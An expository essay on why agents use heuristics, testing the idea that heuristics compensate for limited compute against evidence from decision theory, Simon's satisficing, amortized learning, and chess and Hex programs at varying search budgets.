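# Computational limits as a reason for heuristics

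## Expected utility, search and heuristics

A heuristic is a rule or estimate that replaces part of an exact calculation, usually without any guarantee of reaching the exact answer. A chess player who considers only three of thirty possible moves is using a heuristic, and so is a robot whose trained network picks the next movement without planning ahead. People commonly explain both by a shortage of computing power, or compute, because possible plans multiply too quickly for any agent to examine them all. This explanation is clearly right for some heuristics, but others keep their advantage however much compute the agent gets, because the problem is in its data or its goal. To tell these cases apart, we need a definition of the exact calculation, and the usual one comes from decision theory.

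### The exact calculation

The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

The sum runs over the outcomes o. P(o | A) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is a number for how good o is. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* concerns a walker who may take an umbrella or leave it at home. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Ranking the outcomes would not be enough to settle the choice. If the three values were 4, 2 and 8, the ranking would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher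 expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

Most decisions come in sequences, where the worth of a first step depends on what the agent does afterwards. The possibilities then form a search tree, with a branch for every option at every step. The exact calculation starts at the far ends of the tree, where the utilities are, and works back. Wherever the agent has a choice, it takes the branch with the highest value. Wherever chance intervenes, it averages. In symbols, the value of a situation s is

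V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where a is an action, s′ is a situation that might follow, and V equals U at the end of the tree.

The rule is simple to state, but the tree of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, a problem called the combinatorial explosion. With 30 options at each step (a branching factor of 30), there are 30⁶, or about 7.3 × 10⁸, six-step plans, and a machine that examines a billion plans a second gets through them in under a second. There are 30¹², or about 5.3 × 10¹⁷, twelve-step plans, and the same machine needs about 17 years to examine them. If chance gives every action two possible outcomes, each step has 60 branches, and twelve steps take about 69,000 years.

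A huge number of paths does not by itself make a problem hard, though. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out in his textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* that a world with 100 possible states has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible histories over ten steps. But if what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken, many paths run through the same states, and the agent can calculate the value of each state once and reuse it. With 30 actions, working backward through ten steps takes 100 × 30 × 100 × 10, or three million, multiplications and gives an exact answer without heuristics.

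The difficulty returns when there are many possible states. Fifty independent yes-or-no facts define 2⁵⁰ states, about 10¹⁵, and describing a kitchen well would take many more than fifty facts. Nobody can count on a cleverer algorithm to solve this. The cognitive science paper *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* treats choosing a rational action as a general computational problem and notes that some versions are NP-hard or worse. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance in time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input. Problems without such an algorithm are called intractable.

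### What heuristics do to the tree

Discarding options unexamined reduces the base of the exponential, but the agent never learns where those options would have led. An agent that keeps the 15 most promising of its 30 options at each step has 15¹² twelve-step plans to examine, which takes a day and a half instead of 17 years. If it keeps five, it finishes in a quarter of a second.

An evaluation function estimates how good a position is without searching to the end. The agent can look six steps ahead, for example, score the positions it reaches and stop. This lowers the exponent in the number of positions searched, but the quality of the agent's decision then depends heavily on how accurate the scores are.

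Ordering the search is a milder change, since a complete search returns the same answer in any order. Looking at promising branches first helps an agent that may run out of time. It can also help an agent that has enough time, because finding a good plan early can let it prove that another branch cannot do better and safely skip it. A stopping rule ends the search once a plan meets some threshold, even if a better one remains. A fixed rule replaces the tree search entirely. Schwarz borrows an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in which a person catches a flying ball without computing its path by moving so that the angle to the ball stays within a certain range.

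Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010) prove, in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, that any fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem gives wrong answers on infinitely many inputs. The proof assumes, as nearly all computer scientists do, that NP-hard problems have no fast exact algorithms. If a fast heuristic were wrong on only finitely many inputs, one could store the correct answers for those inputs in a lookup table, check the table first, and run the heuristic on everything else. The result would be a fast exact algorithm, which contradicts the assumption. Mistakes therefore keep occurring as problems get bigger, but the proof doesn't limit how small or rare they can be, so it leaves plenty of room for useful heuristics.

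Van Rooij and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion for psychology. Because a heuristic computes a different function from the one it stands in for, a theorist who finds a mental ability intractable as described, and then says that people manage it "by heuristics", has explained a different ability from the one described. The same applies to any claim that a heuristic maximizes expected utility. The heuristic may do so in most of the cases an agent meets, but whether it does depends on those cases and has to be checked.

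### Searching now or having searched before

An agent can search at the moment of choice, or it can do much of the computation earlier, in training or over the course of evolution, and reuse the result in many later decisions with little further computation. The second approach is amortized computation, and a heuristic acquired this way is a learned shortcut.

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes a general method for solving similar problems repeatedly. Each problem requires finding the y that minimizes an objective function f(y; x), where x describes the circumstances. Amortized optimization trains a model to predict a good y directly from x. Amos gives the example of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns compressed descriptions of images. Finding good descriptions from scratch for a batch of 1,024 images takes 8 seconds, while the trained model produces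 descriptions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. If training took an hour, the time saved would make up for it after 450 batches. Amos distinguishes fully amortized models, which don't use the objective function after training, from semi-amortized models, which still use it to find an answer, for instance by improving a learned first guess.

Recent work in robotics shows the same trade-off. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) describes a system that trains a network on the movements its own planner discovers. On a task in which a robot arm picks up an object and puts it somewhere else, switching the planner off after training cut the time per action from 34.25 to 8.61 milliseconds, and the arm still succeeded 99% of the time. By then the network had learned from the planner's results, but replanning at every step still helped during training.

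*LeFlow* (2026) draws 64 candidate plans from a trained generator and checks them against a fixed model of the world. The paper compares this shortcut with the cross-entropy method, a search that repeatedly samples plans and closes in on the best. *LeFlow* took about a tenth of the planning time and had a higher success rate on every benchmark, so saving time cannot be the only reason to use such a shortcut instead of a longer search. But the cross-entropy method is itself an incomplete search, and it might catch up with more computation.

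*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) notes that amortized computation, in the form of a learned policy, is quick in each case but needs wide experience to generalize well. A change of goal can also make the stored work obsolete. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), a survey of planning for agents that see only part of their situation, counts the ability to handle a changing task as an advantage of searching on the spot, though the search has to meet real-time deadlines. Combining the two methods often takes the least computation, because values computed in advance let the agent search less far ahead and still choose well.

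Finding a heuristic also takes computation. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* makes this point about rules of thumb such as betting on the more famous contestant. The rule works well if fame goes with winning, but that correlation doesn't show that learning or evolution could discover the rule with a feasible amount of computation. An amortized heuristic can seem to need almost no computation when used because the work of finding it was done earlier.

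### Simon and the good-enough option

The idea that limited agents need their own account of rationality goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) wanted to replace economic theory's agent, who has perfect information and unlimited ability to calculate, with one whose behavior is "compatible with the access to information and the computational capacities" that organisms have. He later called this bounded rationality.

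Herbert Simon's main proposal is now known as satisficing. The agent uses a threshold, called the aspiration level, to divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and takes the first option it finds whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. The threshold rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so the search does not go on forever.

Simon tried the method on chess. White, at move 20, looks for a line that leads to a clearly won position, then checks Black's replies and drops the line only if one of them spoils the win. In two middle-game positions, he estimated that sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, or roughly 30 options a move. A machine checking a billion continuations a second would need some 30 million years to check them all. Simon's procedure examined fewer than 100. Two positions are little evidence,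 and he said that the saving depends on a good share of won chess positions being recognizable as won.

His other example, the sale of a house, works differently. Offers arrive day by day, and the seller must set a price above which to accept. Simon shows in an appendix that the best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting. Suppose one offer comes each day for three days, every price between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and the seller must accept on the third day. The acceptance prices can then easily be worked out by hand. The seller can expect $15,000 on the third day, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything lower. With that rule, the seller can expect $16,250 by waiting for the second day, so $16,250 is the acceptance price for the first day.

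A real seller doesn't know the distribution of offers. Simon points out that setting the best price takes almost complete knowledge of it, and that a seller without this knowledge will start high and adjust as offers come in. The seller could do the calculation in a minute but lacks the facts, whereas a chess player knows the rules, the position and the goal and lacks only computation. Simon's 1953 draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, written for the RAND Corporation, mentioned only "limited computational ability" in its summary, whereas the published paper mentioned limits on both information and computation. Much of the later discussion of bounded rationality doesn't distinguish between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes Simon in 1957 on people "who satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize", which fits the chess player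 far better than the seller.

### A standard for acts, or a way of choosing them

None of this refutes the principle of maximizing expected utility, because the principle can be read either as a standard for judging acts better or worse or as a procedure that the agent must carry out in its head. Schwarz's *Bounded Rationality* defends the first reading. A person who brushes their teeth out of habit, or who walks to the shop because they decided to ten minutes ago, may well be doing what has the highest expected utility without computing anything. On this reading, habits and heuristics are ways of meeting the standard with little thought, and an agent for whom thinking takes time and effort ought to use them.

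In Schwarz's blog post *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, the argument goes a step further and reaches an odd result. Let the walker have a third option besides taking and leaving the umbrella: sit down, calculate both expected utilities, and then do whichever is better. The calculation ends in one of the two original acts, minus the cost of the time it took. If p is the probability that it ends in taking the umbrella,

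EU(calculate) = p × (5 − cost) + (1 − p) × (4 − cost)

Subtracting 0.5 for the effort of calculating leaves at most 4.5, less than the 5 for taking the umbrella without calculating. The same is true for any numbers, because an average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one, so it seems that nobody should ever calculate.

One reply is that calculating is an alternative to other ways of deciding, such as following instinct, and not to the acts themselves. Schwarz doubts this, since the agent would then need a way of choosing a way of deciding, and so on without end. He finds another reply more convincing. An ideal agent is certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows, so it already knows the result of the calculation and would gain nothing by doing it. Two such agents playing chess would agree a draw, or one would resign, before the first move, because the rules already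 determine the result of perfect play. The statistician Leonard Savage saw the same problem in his own theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example of a person who must bet on a remote digit of π and who, to comply fully with the theory, would have to compute the digit even if that cost more than the prize. Only agents that fall short of the ideal face the question of when to calculate. For them the answer depends on what theorists call the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision from one more step of thought, minus any utility lost by taking that step.

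Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, think the distinction between standard and procedure protects expected utility theory from the objection about computational limits less than it seems to. Economists often say that people choose *as if* they maximized expected utility, however they actually decide. But if someone's choices really match the solutions of an intractable problem, then that person has solved it, by whatever means. Ten goods in a shop already make 1,024 possible baskets, and a typical American supermarket stocks over 40,000 items. This is a good objection to the claim that people meet the standard everywhere, but it has much less force against the claim that they meet it often. Intractability is a property of a problem across all its instances, including the hardest, and a shopper who buys the same bread every week never faces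 most of them.

### The compute-shortfall explanation and how to test it

The compute-shortfall explanation is the claim that a heuristic helps because the agent lacks the compute to finish the exact calculation. If so, the heuristic's advantage should shrink as the agent's compute increases. One can test this by giving the agent more compute while keeping its information, goal and model (its description of how actions lead to outcomes) fixed. The advantage is how much better the agent does with the heuristic than when it uses the same amount of compute to get as far as it can with the exact calculation.

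Schwarz's chapter contains a clear case of computational limits giving someone a reason to guess. Someone offers you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You have all the information you need, but in ten seconds you can hardly do better than guess. With a few minutes, you could divide by the primes in turn until you reached the forty-second, 181, which goes in 457 times. The extra computing time is the only change, and it removes the reason to guess.

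A comparison between a heuristic and a completed expected utility calculation has to use real results. By the agent's own model and goal, the calculation can never do worse, because it finds the maximum by definition. If the heuristic gets better real results, something in the model, the data or the goal must be wrong.

Learned shortcuts can be limited by information as well as compute, and the two are easy to confuse in training. *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, a post written at the AI company Conjecture, argues that search and amortized computation give different results even with infinite compute, because search finds the best solution to the problem while a trained model finds the best guess that its training data support. A reader objected in the comments that an agent could use the extra compute to generate more data. This works in chess, where a program that knows the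 rules can generate more games by playing itself, but a doctor with records of 200 patients cannot produce another patient's record by computation. Extra compute can therefore substitute for extra information only if the agent's model can already produce the missing cases.

People also tend to merge claims about unlimited compute with claims about the compute somebody could really have. A heuristic that would be useless with unlimited compute can still be indispensable on every machine that anyone will ever build, because with 30 options at each step, a thousand times more compute extends exhaustive search by only about two steps.

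The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* retells an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, in which an ultra-fast supercomputer checks 140 independent beliefs for consistency by going through every combination of true and false. There are about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations, and checking them all would take 20 billion years, even at the roughly 2 × 10²⁴ combinations a second that the estimate implies. Ten more beliefs would multiply the number of combinations by 1,024.

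Two rival explanations of a heuristic's success predict that its lead will not shrink as compute increases. If data are scarce, extra compute may only fit the noise in a small sample more closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that giving every factor equal weight commonly predicts better on small data sets than weights chosen to fit the data best. The simple rule should then keep its lead on a faster machine. If the model or the objective is faulty, a more thorough search is better at finding plans that score well by mistake, so the heuristic's lead may even grow. Because a heuristic can succeed for more than one of these reasons, including limited compute, its lead can also be expected to shrink partway and then stop shrinking in some cases.

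## Chess and Hex: learned evaluation and search at different compute budgets

Board games suit this test well because compute is almost the only limit on a chess program, as it is on Simon's chess player. Researchers can also give the program ten or a thousand times more compute and count how many more games it wins.

### Shannon's estimate and his remedy

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the shortage before anyone had written a complete chess program. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position. A move by White and a reply by Black then give about 10³ possibilities, and a game of 40 moves a side gives 10¹²⁰. A machine that spent a microsecond on each would need more than 10¹⁰⁶ years to choose its first move. (Shannon wrote "over 10⁹⁰ years", which is true but far too modest.)

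Shannon also considered a dictionary that lists the right move for every possible position. There are far fewer positions than games, because many orders of moves lead to the same position. Shannon put the number of positions at roughly 10⁴³, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives 10⁴⁷. Even with the smaller figure, a machine that processed a billion positions a second would take more than 10²⁶ years to fill the dictionary.

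Shannon's remedy was to look a few moves ahead and then score the position with an evaluation function. His example gives each side a total and subtracts Black's from White's. A queen counts for 9 points, a rook for 5, a bishop or a knight for 3 and a pawn for 1. The king counts for 200, so checkmate outweighs everything else. Each side also loses half a point for each instance of three kinds of pawn weakness and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move it has. If White has a rook where Black has a knight, but White has ten fewer legal moves and all else is equal, the score is 5 − 3 − 1, or +1. Shannon called the half point and the tenth of a point his own rough estimates.

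An exact evaluation of a chess position would have only three possible values, for a win, a draw and a loss. Shannon thought his function should have many more, because being a queen ahead is an easy win and being a pawn ahead is a hard one. That difference matters only to players who can make mistakes, since a perfect player would win either way.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Shannon's program chooses a move by working backward from the scored positions, using a rule called minimax. On White's turns it takes the highest value among the available moves, and on Black's turns the lowest, because low values favor Black. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to score. Black's best replies leave White with +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first.

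Later programs used alpha-beta pruning, which gives the same answer as minimax but skips much of the tree. Suppose the program has calculated that White's first move is worth +1, and the first reply it examines to the second move leads to −7. It can stop examining the second move there, because Black's other replies could only lower that move's value and White already has a better one. If the program also starts with Black's best reply to the third move, it scores five positions instead of nine. The method is named after two numbers the program updates during the search. Alpha is the score White can already guarantee, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to. Once alpha reaches beta, the rest of the branch cannot affect the choice.

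How much alpha-beta pruning saves depends on the order in which the program searches moves. With b moves at each turn and an even number d of turns, the best order cuts the number of positions scored from bᵈ to 2b^(d/2) − 1. For 30 moves and six turns, this is a cut from 729 million positions to 53,999. The worst order saves nothing. Chess programs therefore use heuristics to guess which move is best before they search it, solely to save compute.

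Even with perfect move ordering, alpha-beta search would have to examine about 2 × 10⁶⁰ of the 10¹²⁰ variations Shannon estimated. Programs therefore still have to stop searching early and rely on an evaluation function, whose errors can lead to bad moves.

Shannon, who did not have alpha-beta pruning, doubted that a machine could search every line. Three moves by each side give about 10⁹ positions, and evaluating them at a microsecond each would take more than 16 minutes per move. A chess master who thought aloud for the psychologist Adriaan de Groot considered 44 positions in all. Searching every line to a fixed depth, which Shannon called type A, also produces false scores, because the search can stop halfway through an exchange of queens, when one side is briefly a queen ahead. He preferred type B programs, which follow only promising lines and stop only in quiet positions.

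The survey *Computer Chess and Search* credits Shannon's paper as the basis for most early chess programs. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was more popular until the 1970s, when more processing power and more efficient algorithms made type A programs stronger. Type B's heuristic of discarding most moves unexamined thus lost much of its advantage as compute grew, as the compute-shortfall explanation predicts, although the better algorithms also contributed. Today's programs still keep some of type B's selectivity.

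Chess programs still use evaluation functions. Stockfish, the strongest program of the classical kind, estimates the value of the position at the end of each line it searches, though recent versions use a small neural network to do this. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) reports a rating of 3652 for Stockfish in April 2026, against 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with a different design.

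### How AlphaZero searches

Leela's design comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. *Learning to Play* shows that it had a higher rating than the rival programs in all three games, and notes that nobody had managed to write successful heuristics for Go by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. AlphaZero needs far more arithmetic for each position, so it did not necessarily use less compute.

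One neural network does two jobs in AlphaZero. Its policy output gives every legal move a probability, which is higher for moves that look worth playing. Its value output estimates how the game will end. Monte Carlo tree search then uses both to build a tree one position at a time. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, uses a search of this kind, in which each pass starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move a with the highest

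Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is a position, a is a move, and Q(s, a) is the average value the search has found so far after playing a in s. P(s, a) is the policy's probability for a, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a in s, and c is a constant. The first term favors moves that have done well, and the second favors moves that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

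When a pass reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it and the program adds it to the tree. The program then uses the position's value to update the averages along the path, reversing the sign at every turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. It repeats these passes until the budget runs out, then plays the move with the most visits.

Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10. Its total is 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 10 / 81, or about 0.21. Move B has a probability of 0.1, four visits and an average value of 0.05. Its total is 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.1 × 10 / 5, or 0.35, so it gets the next visit. If B's average stays at 0.05, it gets five visits in a row, including this one, before the search returns to A. If one of those visits finds a strong continuation, B's average rises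 and the search stays with B.

The second term for a neglected move keeps growing as visits to the position accumulate, so the search keeps returning to every move with a probability above zero. In a game that must end, its estimates should therefore approach the values of perfect play if it runs long enough, however poor the network is. With a good network, the search finds a strong move much sooner.

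Training feeds the results of search back into the network. The policy learns to match the share of visits each move received during search, and the value output learns to predict the results of finished games. The next search then starts from better guesses, so training amortizes the computation done in earlier searches.

Because search and evaluation help each other, a program's overall strength does not show how much each contributes. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, warn that a mediocre search can look strong with an accurate heuristic, and a good search can fail with bad estimates. They keep the search the same when they compare heuristics. An even simpler method is to remove the search and see how well the network plays alone.

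### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to build as much of Stockfish's search as possible into a network. They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, allowing 50 milliseconds for each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of about 24 years on a single processor. They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To play, it predicts a value for each legal move and picks the move with the highest value, without examining any replies. It cannot be relying on memory, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training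 data.

A tournament compared the transformer with other programs, with and without search.

| Program | How it chooses a move | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | policy only | 1777 |
| AlphaZero | value of each legal move | 1992 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | policy only | 2292 |
| Leela Chess Zero | value of each legal move | 2418 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 |
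| Transformer, 270 million parameters | predicted value of each legal move | 2299 |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds for each legal move | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds for the whole position | 2935 |

These are Elo ratings, in which a lead of D points corresponds to an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a win. Searching with 400 simulations adds 566 points to Leela's policy, so Leela with search should score about 96% against the policy alone. The transformer is rated 412 points below the Stockfish version that produced its training data.

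The two versions of Stockfish both search for about 1.5 seconds per position, but the one that must divide that time equally among the roughly 30 legal moves is rated 224 points lower. The other can drop bad moves quickly and spend its time on the serious candidates, which probably accounts for most of the difference.

Ruoss and colleagues also report a rating of 2895 for the transformer in blitz games against people on Lichess, and call this grandmaster level. Elo ratings have meaning only relative to a pool of opponents, so this figure doesn't belong in the table, where it would make the transformer look stronger than the engine it was trained on. Against other programs on Lichess, the same transformer was rated 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. People tend to resign lost games that the transformer might have failed to win, the two pools rarely play each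 other so their ratings may not match, and programs may punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

Some of the transformer's weaknesses come from missing information. Its input leaves out nearly all the earlier moves, so it cannot recognize when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. The labels also gave every forced mate a winning chance of 100%, so they did not distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. In overwhelmingly won positions, the transformer sometimes switched between plans and failed to finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all scored above 99%. More training on the same labels would not have taught the network which mate was faster, but a short search can identify it by applying the rules of chess.

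A better network design can also reduce computation. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, gave their network a better way to represent how the squares relate to one another. Its policy reached 2347 on the same scale with about a thirtieth of the computation per move.

Monroe and Chalmers's network also recognized a likely draw that Stockfish missed after searching 11 billion positions. In a championship game against Stockfish, Leela saved a losing position by building a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. Monroe and Chalmers's network evaluates the critical position as a likely draw and gives the only drawing move a probability of 92.8%. Stockfish's search still gave one side an advantage of seven pawns, and its evaluation stayed above three pawns, which normally means a nearly certain win, for more than 100 moves. In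 principle, a deep enough search would have corrected the evaluation, because the game is drawn after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but 11 billion positions were not nearly enough.

Networks without search do worse on positions that require calculating further ahead. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tested a version of Monroe and Chalmers's design that Leela's developers had released. The network solved 99.9% of positions with a mate in one, 92.6% with a mate in three and 58.0% with a mate in five. Its policy picks each move in a single pass, although researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside such networks.

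Miłosz and colleagues trained the network further through games against itself, still without search. This raised its accuracy on mates in four from 77% to 81%, but added at most about 17 points to its rating. They trained another copy only on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy rose from 93.85% to 96.80% on 100,000 unseen puzzles and from 60% to 68% on a harder set, but its rating fell by 258 points. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

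Miłosz and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the puzzle positions and those that arise in the network's own games. A puzzle always has a winning or saving move to find, while many ordinary positions call for a quiet one. The training had therefore improved the shortcut for puzzles rather than for ordinary play. Both copies used the same compute for each move, so a shortage of compute during play cannot explain the drop.

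### One network at five search budgets

Braun measured the effect of search on a much smaller network, with 6.32 million parameters. It trained on 3.25 million games against itself over two and a half days, on eight graphics cards that cost $43.20 to rent. The training games involved an estimated 100 billion simulations. Braun then played the finished network against an older version of Stockfish with fixed search limits. He also used distillation to train a student network, 13.4 times smaller, on positions and search results saved from the full network's training run.

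| Searches per move | Full network | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,658 | not tested |
| 100 | 2,456 | not tested |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | not tested |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 2,697 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 2,873 |

Braun's scale depends on this set of opponents, so these ratings are not comparable with those from Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. More search helps at every step in the table, though theorists have built game trees in which it hurts. The gains shrink as the budget grows, from 469 points between 100 and 1,000 searches to 189 for the next tenfold increase and 137 for the last. At the two largest budgets, the program also followed several lines at once to save time, which makes each search slightly less well informed. The largest budget, 100,000 searches, takes an estimated five seconds or less.

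The student's results don't suggest that ten times more search comes close to making up for its weaker heuristic. The full network leads by 417 points when each runs 10,000 searches and by 378 when each runs 100,000. The 39-point drop is well within the margin of error for matches of 100 games. The student's true rating at 100,000 searches may be somewhat higher than estimated, because it played only one opponent, which it beat easily at that budget, and easy opponents tended to produce lower rating estimates in Braun's other matches.

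In Braun's earlier distillation experiments, the gap between student and teacher even grew with more search. One student trailed its teacher by 176 points when each had 25 searches, and by 258 when each had 250. Braun attributes this to deeper search amplifying the advantage of the teacher's better first guesses.

Each search takes less compute for the student than for its teacher, because the student's network is smaller. In another of Braun's experiments, a student with a thirteenth of its teacher's parameters trailed it by 291 points when each did 64 searches. The student could do 186 searches in the time the teacher took for 64, which cut the gap to 166 points. It was only about three times as fast because managing the tree and moving data also take time. The student drew level only at 850 searches, which equalized the arithmetic inside the networks but would have taken the student much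 longer than the teacher's 64.

The final comparison also allows a rough correction for arithmetic. If the arithmetic in each evaluation is proportional to the number of parameters, 1,000 searches by the full network take about as much arithmetic as 13,400 by the student. The full network's rating is then 2,925, and the student's would be around 2,720, judging from its results at 10,000 and 100,000 searches, so the full network still leads by about 200 points. It would lead by about the same amount with 10,000 searches against 134,000 if the student kept improving at the same rate. The better heuristic seems to keep its advantage at equal arithmetic, though these estimates rest on only a few matches.

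This result is compatible with the compute-shortfall explanation, which says that the advantage should shrink as compute increases, because ten times more compute is still a tiny step toward an exhaustive search of chess. With 30 possible moves at each turn, it extends an exhaustive search by only about two-thirds of a turn. If both networks could search to the end of every game, both would play perfectly and the advantage would be zero. The explanation is right about that limit, but 10,000 to 100,000 searches is too far from it for us to infer what happens in that range. There, a better evaluation and more search both make the program stronger, and neither makes the other unnecessary.

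The student can still match the full network's strength by searching more, but it needs more than 100,000 searches to achieve what the full network does with 1,000.

### Hex: when compute is nearly enough

Researchers can study what happens closer to the limit in the board game Hex, because they can make the board as small as they like. Two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against one another in matches of 1,024 games, normally with a search tree of 64 positions for each move.

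Ratings usually have no natural zero. On Hex boards up to 9×9, however, the program MoHex plays perfectly, so Jones set its rating to zero and gave every imperfect player a negative rating. The best networks performed as well as MoHex in matches of 128 games, which is strong evidence, but not proof, that they play perfectly or nearly so.

In Hex, ten times more training compute raises a network's Elo rating by about 500 points until it nears perfect play. Over the same range, a network with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games. Each increase in board size, such as from 8×8 to 9×9, multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board needs 7⁶, or about 118,000, times as much as a 3×3 board.

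The number of possible boards grows much faster. If each cell can be empty, black or white, a 9×9 board has 3¹⁷, or about 130 million, times as many arrangements as an 8×8 board. Many of them could never occur in a game, but the increase is still far more than a factor of seven. The networks don't need to learn each arrangement separately, because what they learn from some positions carries over to others.

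Learning makes the growth much slower, but a factor of seven for each step up in board size is still exponential. Training a network to play perfectly on a 9×9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued, an 11×11 board would take about six days and a 19×19 board nearly 100,000 years.

Jones also varied the number of positions searched, from one to 512, to see whether search could replace training. On the 9×9 board, using ten times as much training compute cut the compute needed for each move by a factor of about 15 at the same strength, until there was no search left to cut. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training. He explains the result by the fact that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

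Whether the exchange saves compute overall depends on how much the program will play. Let T be the original training compute and S the original compute for each move. After M moves, the original program has used T + M × S, and the one with more training has used 10T + M × S/15. The totals are equal when M × S is about 9.6T, which means the original program has spent nearly ten times its training compute on playing. Past that point the extra training lowers the total, so it makes sense for a program that will play millions of games but not for one that will play only a few.

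This is good evidence for the compute-shortfall explanation. Over the range that Jones tested, more compute during play can replace some of what a network has learned, at a fairly steady rate. Hex networks can also reach perfect play, which chess programs have not done in chess. Once a well-trained network plays perfectly, it cannot gain from more search, so its lead over a weaker network must shrink whenever the weaker one improves.

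### Games with exact answers

A few games can be played perfectly without heuristics. Shannon's example was Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from piles. A simple rule determines who can win, using the number of matches in each pile, written in binary with one number under another. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win. For example, piles of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. The rule takes hardly any compute and has been proved exact, so more compute would not improve on it.

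Nobody has found such a formula for chess, but exact answers exist for positions with few pieces. Programmers create endgame tables by working backward from every checkmate. They mark the positions from which a player can reach a checkmate in one move, then the positions in which every move leads to a position already marked as won for the opponent, and continue in this way until they can mark no more. The unmarked positions are draws. Tables now cover positions with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion in all. When a program's search reaches one of these positions, it can look up the result instead of estimating who is winning.

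Endgame tables amortize computation with no loss of accuracy, but they don't make Shannon's dictionary of all chess positions feasible, because each additional piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly a hundred and the game starts with 32 pieces.

Exact answers also let researchers check learned evaluations. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) compared networks trained on Connect Four with the true values from an alpha-beta solver. Larger networks came closer to the true values. The networks were most accurate in the positions that came up most often, which were mainly early in the game and took the solver longest. This is a good reason to combine the two methods in Connect Four, since search can more quickly solve the rarer late positions, where the networks are less accurate.

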